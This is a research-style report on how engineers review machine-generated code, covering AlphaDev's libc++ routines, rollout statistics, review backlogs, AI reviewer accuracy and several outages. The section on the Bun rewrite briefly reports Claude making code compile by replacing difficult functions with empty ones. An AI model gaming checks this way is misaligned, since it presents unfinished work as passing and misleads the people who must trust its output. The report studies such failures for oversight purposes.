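Responsibility is a separate argument for human sign-off. An engineer who will have to deal with a failure has a reason to look harder beforehand, and will know which change to revert when something breaks. This is useful even if the engineer finds nothing wrong. But if they had no realistic way of finding the fault, signing off mostly determines who gets the blame.

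### AlphaDev's public review

Google's internal reviews are private, but parts of the review of code from AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system, are public. AlphaDev, presented in 2023, used reinforcement learning to build short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. No language model wrote the routines, but their reviewers also had to decide whether to accept code that a machine had found.

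In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (January 2022), Gelmi proposed adding new routines for sorting three, four and five numbers to libc++, an open-source implementation of the C++ standard library. `std::sort` uses such routines to help sort longer lists. Gelmi disclosed that reinforcement learning had generated the new routines and reported statistically significant speedups on three types of processor.

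One of AlphaDev's discoveries is small enough to check by hand. It applies to sorting three numbers in places X, Y and Z when the numbers in Y and Z are already in order. The old method compares X with Z, puts the larger number in Z and copies the smaller one into X. It then compares the smaller number with Y and swaps the two if necessary. AlphaDev left out the copy into X. If the smaller number was already in X, the copy changes nothing. If it came from Z, it is at least as large as Y's number, which then overwrites it in X. With 7, 3 and 5, for example, the old method writes 5 into X and then replaces it with 3. A programmer who publishes as justine (2023) marks the deleted instruction in an annotated listing.

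These routines are also easy to test completely. They only compare and move numbers, so the outcome depends on the order of the inputs, not their exact values. Counting ties, three numbers can come in 13 different orders and five numbers in 541, so a test can try them all.

The early comments were mostly about speed rather than the code's logic. Two days after the submission, Klauser (2022) noted that the benchmarks for lists of four were "generally pretty bad", but hadn't yet looked closely at the logic. O'Dwyer (2022) replied that slower sorting of tiny lists seemed a good trade for faster sorting of long ones. Accepting that trade is a decision about the objective, and benchmarks couldn't settle it. O'Dwyer also said he had "just glanced briefly" at the code.

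In the same message, though, O'Dwyer noted that the code seemed to make unnecessary copies of the comparator, the function a program supplies to decide which of two items comes first. Copying is harmless for a simple comparator but can be slow for one that carries a lot of data. The library already had a test for this, and O'Dwyer asked why it hadn't failed. Two weeks later, O'Dwyer raised the problem again, guessed that the test's inputs never reached the new code, and asked for extra cases that did. Gelmi's next revision changed both the test and the sorting code.

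O'Dwyer therefore found a likely flaw in the code and a gap in its evaluator after only a brief look. Knowing the library seems to have mattered more than having a lot of time. The flaw may well have been in code that people wrote around the generated routines, so a team that reviews only those routines could miss a similar one.

LLVM (2022), the project that maintains libc++, added the routines on 8 April, 74 days after Gelmi submitted them. The listed reviewers include Klauser and the library's maintainer, Louis Dionne. More than two years later, Klauser simplified how the library chooses between the branchless and ordinary routines, according to LLVM's change log. So people who didn't write the routines could still maintain the code around them.

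Understanding the code also helps engineers decide what to optimize next, as Kutenin's explanation of the speedup shows. AlphaDev cut the routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 and the one for five from 46 to 43. These cuts hardly show in benchmarks, because the processor could run the deleted instructions alongside other work. Most of the 2–3% gain on whole numbers came from replacing jumps, whose direction the processor has to guess, with instructions that need no guess. Engineers who saw only the total gain might have kept trying to delete instructions.

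The review went well, but the conditions were unusually good. The change was small, the reviewers knew the library thoroughly, and nobody seems to have been in a hurry.

### Readable code and a counterintuitive circuit

In Sequoia Capital's interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, Kohli stresses debugging, one of the reasons Google gave for preferring readable code in Borg. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Borg's evolved rule had already been in production for over a year, long enough that someone could have needed to explain a strange placement.

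Readable code is also easier to change. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria describe FM Logistic's new algorithm as a set of clear rules that warehouse teams can review and adjust. Kohli adds that when a search produces several solutions with equal scores, readable code would let a person choose the simplest or most elegant, though he says this quality has no crisp definition.

Reading the code helps engineers less when a good result looks wrong. In the May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a TPU circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient that it was integrated directly into the silicon". It isn't clear whether he means the 2025 rewrite that removed bits, which the white paper calls simple, or a later design.

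If the designers did find the circuit counterintuitive, they can't have approved it mainly because it looked right. They probably relied more on the verification discussed earlier, which would be reasonable. A proof that two circuits are equivalent is much better evidence than an expert's impression, and designers who rejected everything odd would lose some good circuits. They would still have to decide whether the proof assumed the right inputs, whether the circuit was fast enough, and whether a colleague could safely modify it in the next chip, but they could do so without finding the design intuitive.

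Surprising software is more of a worry, because there is usually no proof that it is correct. Klarna's engineers say AlphaEvolve found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried" for their training pipeline. A reviewer could reasonably ask the team to split such a rewrite into smaller changes and measure each one separately, since some of the surprising parts might contribute nothing.

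Google doesn't appear to have published its approval procedure for AlphaEvolve's output. Novikov and colleagues mention expert checks of the TPU circuit and the FlashAttention code, but they don't say who authorised each release, what evidence that person required or whether anyone has ever rejected a candidate that passed its tests. Google very likely has approval procedures for its chips and its scheduler, but outsiders can't tell whether evolved code gets more scrutiny than code an engineer wrote.

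### Staged rollout in numbers

A staged rollout can help answer questions that nobody can settle by reading the code. It has to show that the change brings the expected gain and that it doesn't cause failures, and these two tests need very different amounts of data.

Take a gain of 0.7%, the size Google reports for Borg, and suppose that performance varies between machines with a standard deviation of 5%. The team runs the old version on one group of machines and the new version on another. The number of machines it needs in each group is

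*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

where *σ* is the variation between machines and *δ* is the gain. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. With *σ* = 5 and *δ* = 0.7, *n* is about 800, so the trial needs 1,600 machines in total. With only 100 in each group, the team could reliably detect a gain of about 2% but would probably miss one of 0.7%.

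The comparison is harder for a scheduler because it chooses among many machines, so a team can't easily run the old rule on one machine and the new rule on its neighbour. The team has to compare whole clusters, and if those also varied by 5%, it would need 800 clusters in each group.

It could instead switch each cluster back and forth between the two rules, so that every cluster is compared with itself. If a cluster's results under the two rules have a correlation of 0.9, about 80 clusters are enough. Long-running jobs placed under one rule are still running after the switch to the other, so each period has to be fairly long.

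Rare faults are a different problem. Suppose a fault strikes on average once in 10,000 machine-days. A one-day trial on 1,000 machines has about a 90% chance of missing it, because

e^(−1,000/10,000) ≈ 0.90

On a fleet of 100,000 machines, the same fault would occur about ten times a day. The table shows the chance that it has appeared at least once by the end of each stage, if a team starts with 100 machines and makes each stage ten times larger than the last.

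| Stage | One day per stage | One week per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machines | 1% | 7% |
| 1,000 machines | 10% | 54% |
| 10,000 machines | 67% | over 99.9% |

If each stage lasts one day, the fault has a 1 in 3 chance of first appearing after the team has released the change to the whole fleet. If each stage lasts a week, the chance is less than 1 in 2,000.

These figures assume that someone recognises the fault when it happens. Machines also crash for other reasons, perhaps once in 1,000 machine-days, so the new fault would raise the rate from 10 crashes in 10,000 machine-days to 11. To detect that increase from crash counts alone, as reliably as in the earlier calculation, the team would need about 1.6 million machine-days in each group. If the fault produced a distinctive error message, a single crash could be enough, so recording the cause of each crash is much more useful than just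 counting crashes.

Running two versions side by side can cause failures too. Kutenin gives the example of a compression program that uses `std::sort` and compares checksums (short codes calculated from data to detect changes) with another service. If only one of the two has the new sorting function, the checksums may disagree even though both versions sort correctly. He warns that this could cause errors for users and even data loss. Google had to keep the old version in a couple of places so teams could switch at their own pace.

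### The outage of June 2025

No trial can reveal a fault if the conditions that trigger it never occur during the trial. Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is an example, though nothing suggests that program search helped write the code.

According to Cyber Security News, on 29 May engineers deployed a new feature in Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within their quotas. Google rolled out the code region by region, according to its incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025). The faulty part never ran during that rollout because only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it.

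On 12 June, someone added such a policy change with unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use data that wasn't there, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Dozens of services were down for up to seven hours.

Google had released the code in stages but not the data that activated it. The two weeks between deployment and failure provided no evidence about the faulty part, and a longer wait wouldn't have either without a policy change to activate it.

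The report attributes the outage to missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code for selected users. In ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google explains that it uses flags to enable features gradually, starting with internal projects, and claims that a flag would have caught the problem in staging. That seems right if the blank fields had arrived while the feature was on in only a few places, but a flag would have made little difference if Google had already turned the feature on everywhere. ITPro also reports that the code had a "red button" for switching off the faulty part, which helps only after a failure has begun.

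Feature flags can also cause incidents. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) describes a separate incident on 19 May, when a configuration change turned off a feature flag by mistake. The resulting problems with virtual machines lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

Evolved code can contain the same kind of hidden trigger. Meta's lookup kernel could run without trouble for years until a table outgrew its fixed limit, and Borg's formula might do the same until a job requested no memory. A longer rollout might never include either condition, but an engineer can find both by reading the code and then write a test that forces them.

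### What a revert cannot undo

A staged rollout limits the damage only if the team can undo the change. Reverting brings back the old code but doesn't undo everything the new code did in the meantime. The table shows how this would work for some of Google's evolved code. Google hasn't reported any of these changes going wrong.

| Change | What happens after a revert | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Borg's scheduling rule | The old rule places new jobs | Earlier jobs stay where they are until they end or Borg moves them |
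| Tile sizes for Gemini's kernel | Later training uses the old sizes | The model keeps the effects of any faulty training steps |
| Spanner's rule for merging data | Later merges follow the old rule | Damaged data needs a backup or another intact copy |
| TPU circuit, once manufactured | No revert is possible | The circuit stays in every chip |

Until a chip goes into production, its design is Verilog code, which engineers can revert like any other code. Afterwards, they may be able to change the software so that it avoids a faulty circuit, which would probably make it run slower. Otherwise they have to correct the design and manufacture new chips. Testing a small first batch can reveal the fault before the company makes thousands more.

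A team can therefore accept a scheduling rule on moderately good evidence if it watches the first clusters closely and can switch back to the old rule. A circuit change is the hardest to undo, so nearly all the evidence for it has to come before manufacture. Engineers also have the best chance of proving a circuit change correct, because equivalence checking works best on circuits.

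## When candidates arrive faster than engineers can review them

Each change needs a reviewer who knows the system well enough to weigh the evidence, and few people do. A program search may discard thousands of candidates and leave engineers with one finalist or a handful, as when JetBrains tried five in its editor. A general coding agent writes a change for one task, such as fixing a bug, then moves on to the next, so reviewers face a steady stream of changes. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) treats AlphaEvolve as a separate kind of tool for much the same reason. Bhati's warning that human review becomes the scarce resource is about coding agents, which might each produce ten plausible patches an hour.

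The available measurements of review load also come from general coding tools. Google and Meta don't appear to have published how many final candidates their engineers review from program search, or how long those candidates wait for review.

The review load from program searches depends on the number of searches and finalists, not the number of candidates. If 200 teams each ran one search a week and submitted one finalist, reviewers would get 40 finalists per working day. Each review may take longer than usual because the reviewer also has to check the evaluator. The number of searches can also grow quickly. Meta's KernelEvolve produced kernels for 480 combinations of operation and chip, and reviewing each for half an hour would take one engineer six working weeks.

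Running searches on many components at once can also produce changes that pass separately but have never been tested together. Each evaluator normally holds the rest of the system fixed, so a new cache policy and a new storage rule might each be tested only with the old version of the other. With 20 changed components, there are 190 such pairs. A team could release the changes one at a time and measure the system after each, but if every rollout took three weeks, the last would finish more than a year after the first began.

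A team can slow down a program search without much harm. The old heuristic still works while its replacement waits for review, so the delay only postpones an improvement. Delaying an agent's fix for a serious bug could do much more harm.

### How delays grow near full capacity

Suppose a team can review 100 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing model gives the average time from submission to decision, in days, as

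1/(100 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Changes waiting or under review, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

For a team that can review 100 changes a day, going from 50 to 99 arrivals a day nearly doubles the work but makes the average time to get a change through review fifty times as long. At 50 arrivals, the team has enough spare time to clear the backlog from a busy morning within hours. At 99, it has room for only one extra change a day, so a backlog of 20 can take weeks to clear.

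The formula treats the team as a single very fast reviewer. If the team has ten people who each review ten changes a day, a decision takes about 0.1 days even when nobody is waiting. The average decision time then rises roughly elevenfold, from 0.1 days to about 1.06, and nearly all of the increase is waiting time. Real arrivals also come in bursts, which make the delays longer. For example, a company may search for new versions of all its kernels when it gets a new chip.

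When more than 100 changes arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing until the team limits submissions, spends less time on each review or lets some changes through without review. At 110 a day, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 200 changes after 20 working days.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through this problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, mainly Cursor and later Claude Code.

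The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose on average from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The researchers checked whether developers had just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and developers worked only about one extra day a month. As He and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show how useful the added code was.

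It's also hard to say how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

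The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average. With that increase, any team that had been using more than 48% of its review capacity would have gone over 100% unless it changed how it reviewed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
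|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in pull requests without human review, because the total number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. Later there were 310, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many.

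The number of pull requests with a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. This was a factor of 1.7, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful review to give, and the extra changes got a quick approval or no human review. But a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and the data don't show how often that happened.

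Delays followed a similar pattern. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, mainly because more pull requests were merged without human comment. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Looking only at the overall time would have hidden the delays that remained in human review. For pull requests that received a commented review, the 90th percentile peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

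The company is probably not typical, because it had generous budgets and many new code repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimated increase in older ones was 12% and could easily have been due to chance. Much of the infrastructure that program search improves is old and heavily optimized, so a general coding agent may produce fewer changes there than expected from the company's average.

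### Whether a flat revert rate shows that quality held

He and colleagues found that the merge rate stayed "essentially flat" and the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, but that means the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Even a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the company has made approval easier.

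Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If half of the new code had been unusable, engineers would almost certainly have had to undo a lot of it. The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the researchers interpret it the same way.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality held. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Code that is needlessly complicated or hard to maintain rarely leads to a revert.

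The study period also left little time for slow-developing faults to appear. AI-authored pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so many of those changes had been in use for five months or less.

A constant revert rate can also hide an increase in total damage. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, an unchanged rate would have meant 3.1 times as many reverts. The rate fell a little, so the actual increase was smaller, but the number and severity of failures matter to the people who respond to them, not their share of all changes.

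The researchers also tested whether developers had to fix their AI-authored code soon after merging it. A developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-authored pull request than after other pull requests. But new features were also 4.8 points more likely, so the developers seem to have been busier in general. The researchers didn't check whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they didn't count fixes by colleagues.

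### Review in open-source projects

Public code repositories show a similar decline in human review, though its size depends on how researchers measure it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, a share that had barely changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

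That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a small number of very active people account for much of it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. These people were therefore already submitting a lot of code that nobody else formally reviewed before they had agents.

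*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI also closed without an explicit review. Developers who owned little of the existing code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is surprising because newcomers are less likely to know what else depends on the code, so their changes would seem to need more checking. Newcomers may be submitting easier changes, a possibility the paper suggests investigating.

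AI-generated code may take people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds at their company, but AI-authored pull requests there took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision. If reviews take longer while arrivals increase, a team reaches its limit sooner. In the earlier example, making every review 20% longer would reduce capacity from 100 a day to about 83, and a team with 90 arrivals a day would start to fall behind.

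### More code than releases

If people are the limit, the amount of finished software should grow much less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from line completion to agents that work alone.

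| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines AI-produced work with human effort. The model's key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

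A simplified version of the model shows how restrictive that is. Suppose one stage of production depends equally on AI-written code *A* and human effort *H*, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. If *A* grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The first doubling therefore produces about four-fifths of the possible gain, and any large increase after that requires more human effort or a process that needs less of it. This example assumes equal weights, and the full model has several stages, but output still has a limit for any elasticity below 1.

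The study doesn't separate review from other possible causes. People also have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for users, and a team might put more changes into each release instead of releasing more often. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them.

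The results also leave out most private business software, including the kind of infrastructure that runs evolved code. A faster kernel doesn't need to attract users, so there are fewer steps between writing it and benefiting from it. Engineers still have to review it and roll it out, and an unlimited supply of candidates does little to help with that.

### How much code companies say AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the Google Cloud Next conference in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The figure was just over a quarter in late 2024. Bhati notes that Anthropic says its coding tool writes most of its code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026.

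The companies reported these numbers themselves, and outsiders can't check them. The numbers also may not be comparable, because one company might count lines that an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool while another counts only changes that an agent wrote from start to finish. Program search probably produced very little of the code, but the numbers don't show how much.

Google's statement that engineers approve the code is only partly reassuring. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. A review rate would be more useful if Google published it with the time engineers spend on each review.

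According to *Vibe Coding*, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 325 hours, or the full working week of about eight engineers.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had to decide on far more code than anyone could read. He had created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors that had troubled Bun. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, so this is a company's account of its own product.

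The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The merged change added just over a million lines. A single reviewer would have had to read more than one line a second, day and night, to finish in the same 11 days.

This wasn't a program search, because nothing scored rival versions and bred from the best. But the old program defined the right behaviour, as an existing kernel does for its replacement, and Sumner relied on several checks:

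- Bun's existing test suite made well over a million individual checks on some platforms. It was in another language, TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without modification. It passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.
- Two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code before it went in. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to find bugs.
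- Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

Sumner mostly reviewed the process that produced the code. When a fault kept recurring, he changed the instructions instead of correcting each instance. For example, when Claude made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, a new rule for the reviewers stopped this within hours.

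By 8 July, less than eight weeks after the merge, the team had fixed all 19 known faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs that step in every version, but Rust removes it from the version that users get, so the feature worked in the debug version and broke in the released one. Reading the two passages side by side is a poor way to find such faults because they look alike.

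Another fault was a temporary number that nobody replaced. It lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The tests and the AI reviewers let it through, but a comment in the code marked the number as temporary, so a careful human reader could well have caught it.

Nineteen faults in half a million lines is very few, but the count includes only those found and reported by July. Sumner lists 128 older bugs that the new version fixes, along with lower memory use and speed gains of 2–5%. Some of these improvements came from work done after the translation.

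People have also used the new version outside the test suite. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on it since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a Bun version number that the project hadn't yet formally released. This supports the claim that Claude Code uses the new version, but it isn't evidence of the version's quality. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, in The Pragmatic Engineer, quotes Sumner's own description of the steps, so it doesn't add an independent check.

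The approach depended on an unusually thorough test suite and an engineer who had written the first version of the original. A company without both would take a much bigger risk with a change of that size.

### The Amazon outages

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault affected many other systems. According to Ars Technica's version of the story, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of AI as not yet fully established.

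Amazon disputed much of this. It said the meeting had reviewed unrelated problems with its shopping site and app from a single week. According to Amazon, none involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool: an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Two other outages, in December 2025, affected Amazon's cloud business, AWS. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports how extensive Amazon said they were, and the blog of the software vendor Tessl quotes Amazon's explanation. The best available account of the March shopping outage is heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*.

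| Outage | Effect | Published cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | One service in parts of mainland China | "User error", according to Amazon | Amazon calls the use of AI tools a coincidence |
| AWS, December 2025 | Apparently nothing that customers could see | The same | The same |
| Shopping site and app, early March 2026 | Almost six hours without purchases, prices or account data | A faulty software update | Disputed: unnamed sources blame AI-generated changes, and Amazon denies that any AI-written code was involved |
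| One of the March shopping incidents, which Amazon doesn't identify | Not published | An engineer followed wrong advice | An AI tool gave the advice |

Amazon did not say in its statement that bad AI advice caused the six-hour outage, though the last two rows may suggest this when read together. The causes of the other incidents from that week don't appear to be public.

The two sides disagree partly because they are counting different things. "Gen-AI assisted changes" could include a change that an engineer wrote after asking an AI tool for advice, while "AI-written code" would not. Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of the internal document described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon's count of one covers a shorter period, only one week's incidents. Both statements could therefore be accurate,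 and neither establishes how often AI-assisted changes have caused outages at Amazon.

PC Gamer and heise online both report that AI-assisted changes at Amazon would now need approval from experienced engineers. PC Gamer adds that this applied to changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon, however, says it introduced no new approval requirements. An outsider can't determine which account is correct without the full briefing note.

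If a company adopted such a rule, it would create a second queue for its most experienced engineers. Suppose senior engineers can approve 30 changes a day and junior colleagues submit 25. A decision then takes 0.2 days on average. At 29 submissions a day it takes a full day, and at 31 the backlog keeps growing. The rule could still be worthwhile for changes whose failure would affect many systems. However, it might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon attributes to an AI tool, because a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date.

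## Automated reviewers, risk tiers and sampling

A company can also keep some control without having a person read every change. Four methods do this, and each leaves different decisions to people.

| Method | What happens to each change | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | A language model reads it and comments, and may approve or reject it | Which comments matter, and whether AI approval is enough to merge |
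| Risk tiers | Rules and a predicted risk determine whether a person reviews it | Where to set the threshold, and which code always needs a person |
| Sampled audits | Most changes pass unexamined, and people study a few closely | How many to audit, what counts as a failure and what follows from one |
| Machine-checked proofs | A program checks a proof that the code meets a written specification | What the specification has to require |

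### What AI reviewers catch

The best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in open-source code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes that had each introduced a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half later. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its first five comments for 71.9% of the changes, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so for 47.7%.

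On 800 changes from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these changes were visible from the change alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set. Finding the rest required knowledge of other code or a test on a running system. This difference explains only about a fifth of the drop. The infrastructure that program search improves is often private too, so the lower results are probably the better guide to performance there.

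The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about 8% of their turns running code and most of the rest reading and searching. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the comment beside it described what the code was supposed to do.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures false alarms, which Yang and colleagues don't. It uses 90 AI-written patches for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. A finalist from a program search is in a similar position, because it has already passed its evaluator. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings and could write and run their own tests.

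| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches, or about 9%. By the researchers' count, 16.7% of Django patches that pass the standard tests fail stricter ones. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong, and Opus at high effort would accept about 75 of them. If its false-alarm rate were average, it would also accept about 762 of the 833 correct ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% to about 9%, which makes the reviewer a useful filter but a poor substitute for a person's approval.

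The true miss rate may be lower, because the original requests for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have required what the stricter test checks. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose tool puts every change through an AI reviewer, so the poor result doesn't appear to promote their employer's product.

#### What happens to the comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) classed 37,512 of 53,086 AI review comments on GitHub (71%) as useful. Two of the most common reasons developers gave for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong and that the design was intentional.

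*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), the analysis of review conversations mentioned earlier, reports a much lower figure. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. The two results are compatible because Cynthia and colleagues mostly counted a comment as useful if a person had marked the discussion as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion, applying an edit and repairing a fault are different things.

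An automated reviewer can miss most defects even when most of its comments are useful. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third. Two of the three setups couldn't run code, which may partly explain why the results are so much lower than those of Yang and colleagues.

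#### Whether people save any attention

The evidence that AI reviewers reduce the work of human reviewers is weak. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company deployment in which the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28, which could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

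AI help can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews at Meta took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, and that collapsing the fixes in the reviewers' view solved this. The code's authors were left to deal with the fixes.

The saving is clearer on a narrower task, checking the many false warnings that traditional bug-finding programs produce. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industry study, explanations from a language model cut the time per warning from about 10 minutes to 3. The best method's recall was still below the 90% that companies expected, so people had to keep checking some of the warnings.

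### Whether two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose a person and a model each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, they still miss 20% together, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, the joint miss rate is

0.04 + 0.16 × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, the pair misses 12%.

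Results from Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of how correlated human and AI misses are. The best AI reviewer missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, so bugs that are hard for people tend to be hard for the model too. Both missed 17.9% of the bugs, compared with about 14% if their misses had been independent. That is a correlation of about 0.17. In the example where each misses 20%, the same correlation would give a joint miss rate of 6.7%.

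The real overlap could be larger, because the benchmark contains only bugs that someone eventually found, not those that people and models have all missed so far. The 50% human miss rate also results from how the benchmark was built, so it doesn't measure how good reviewers are.

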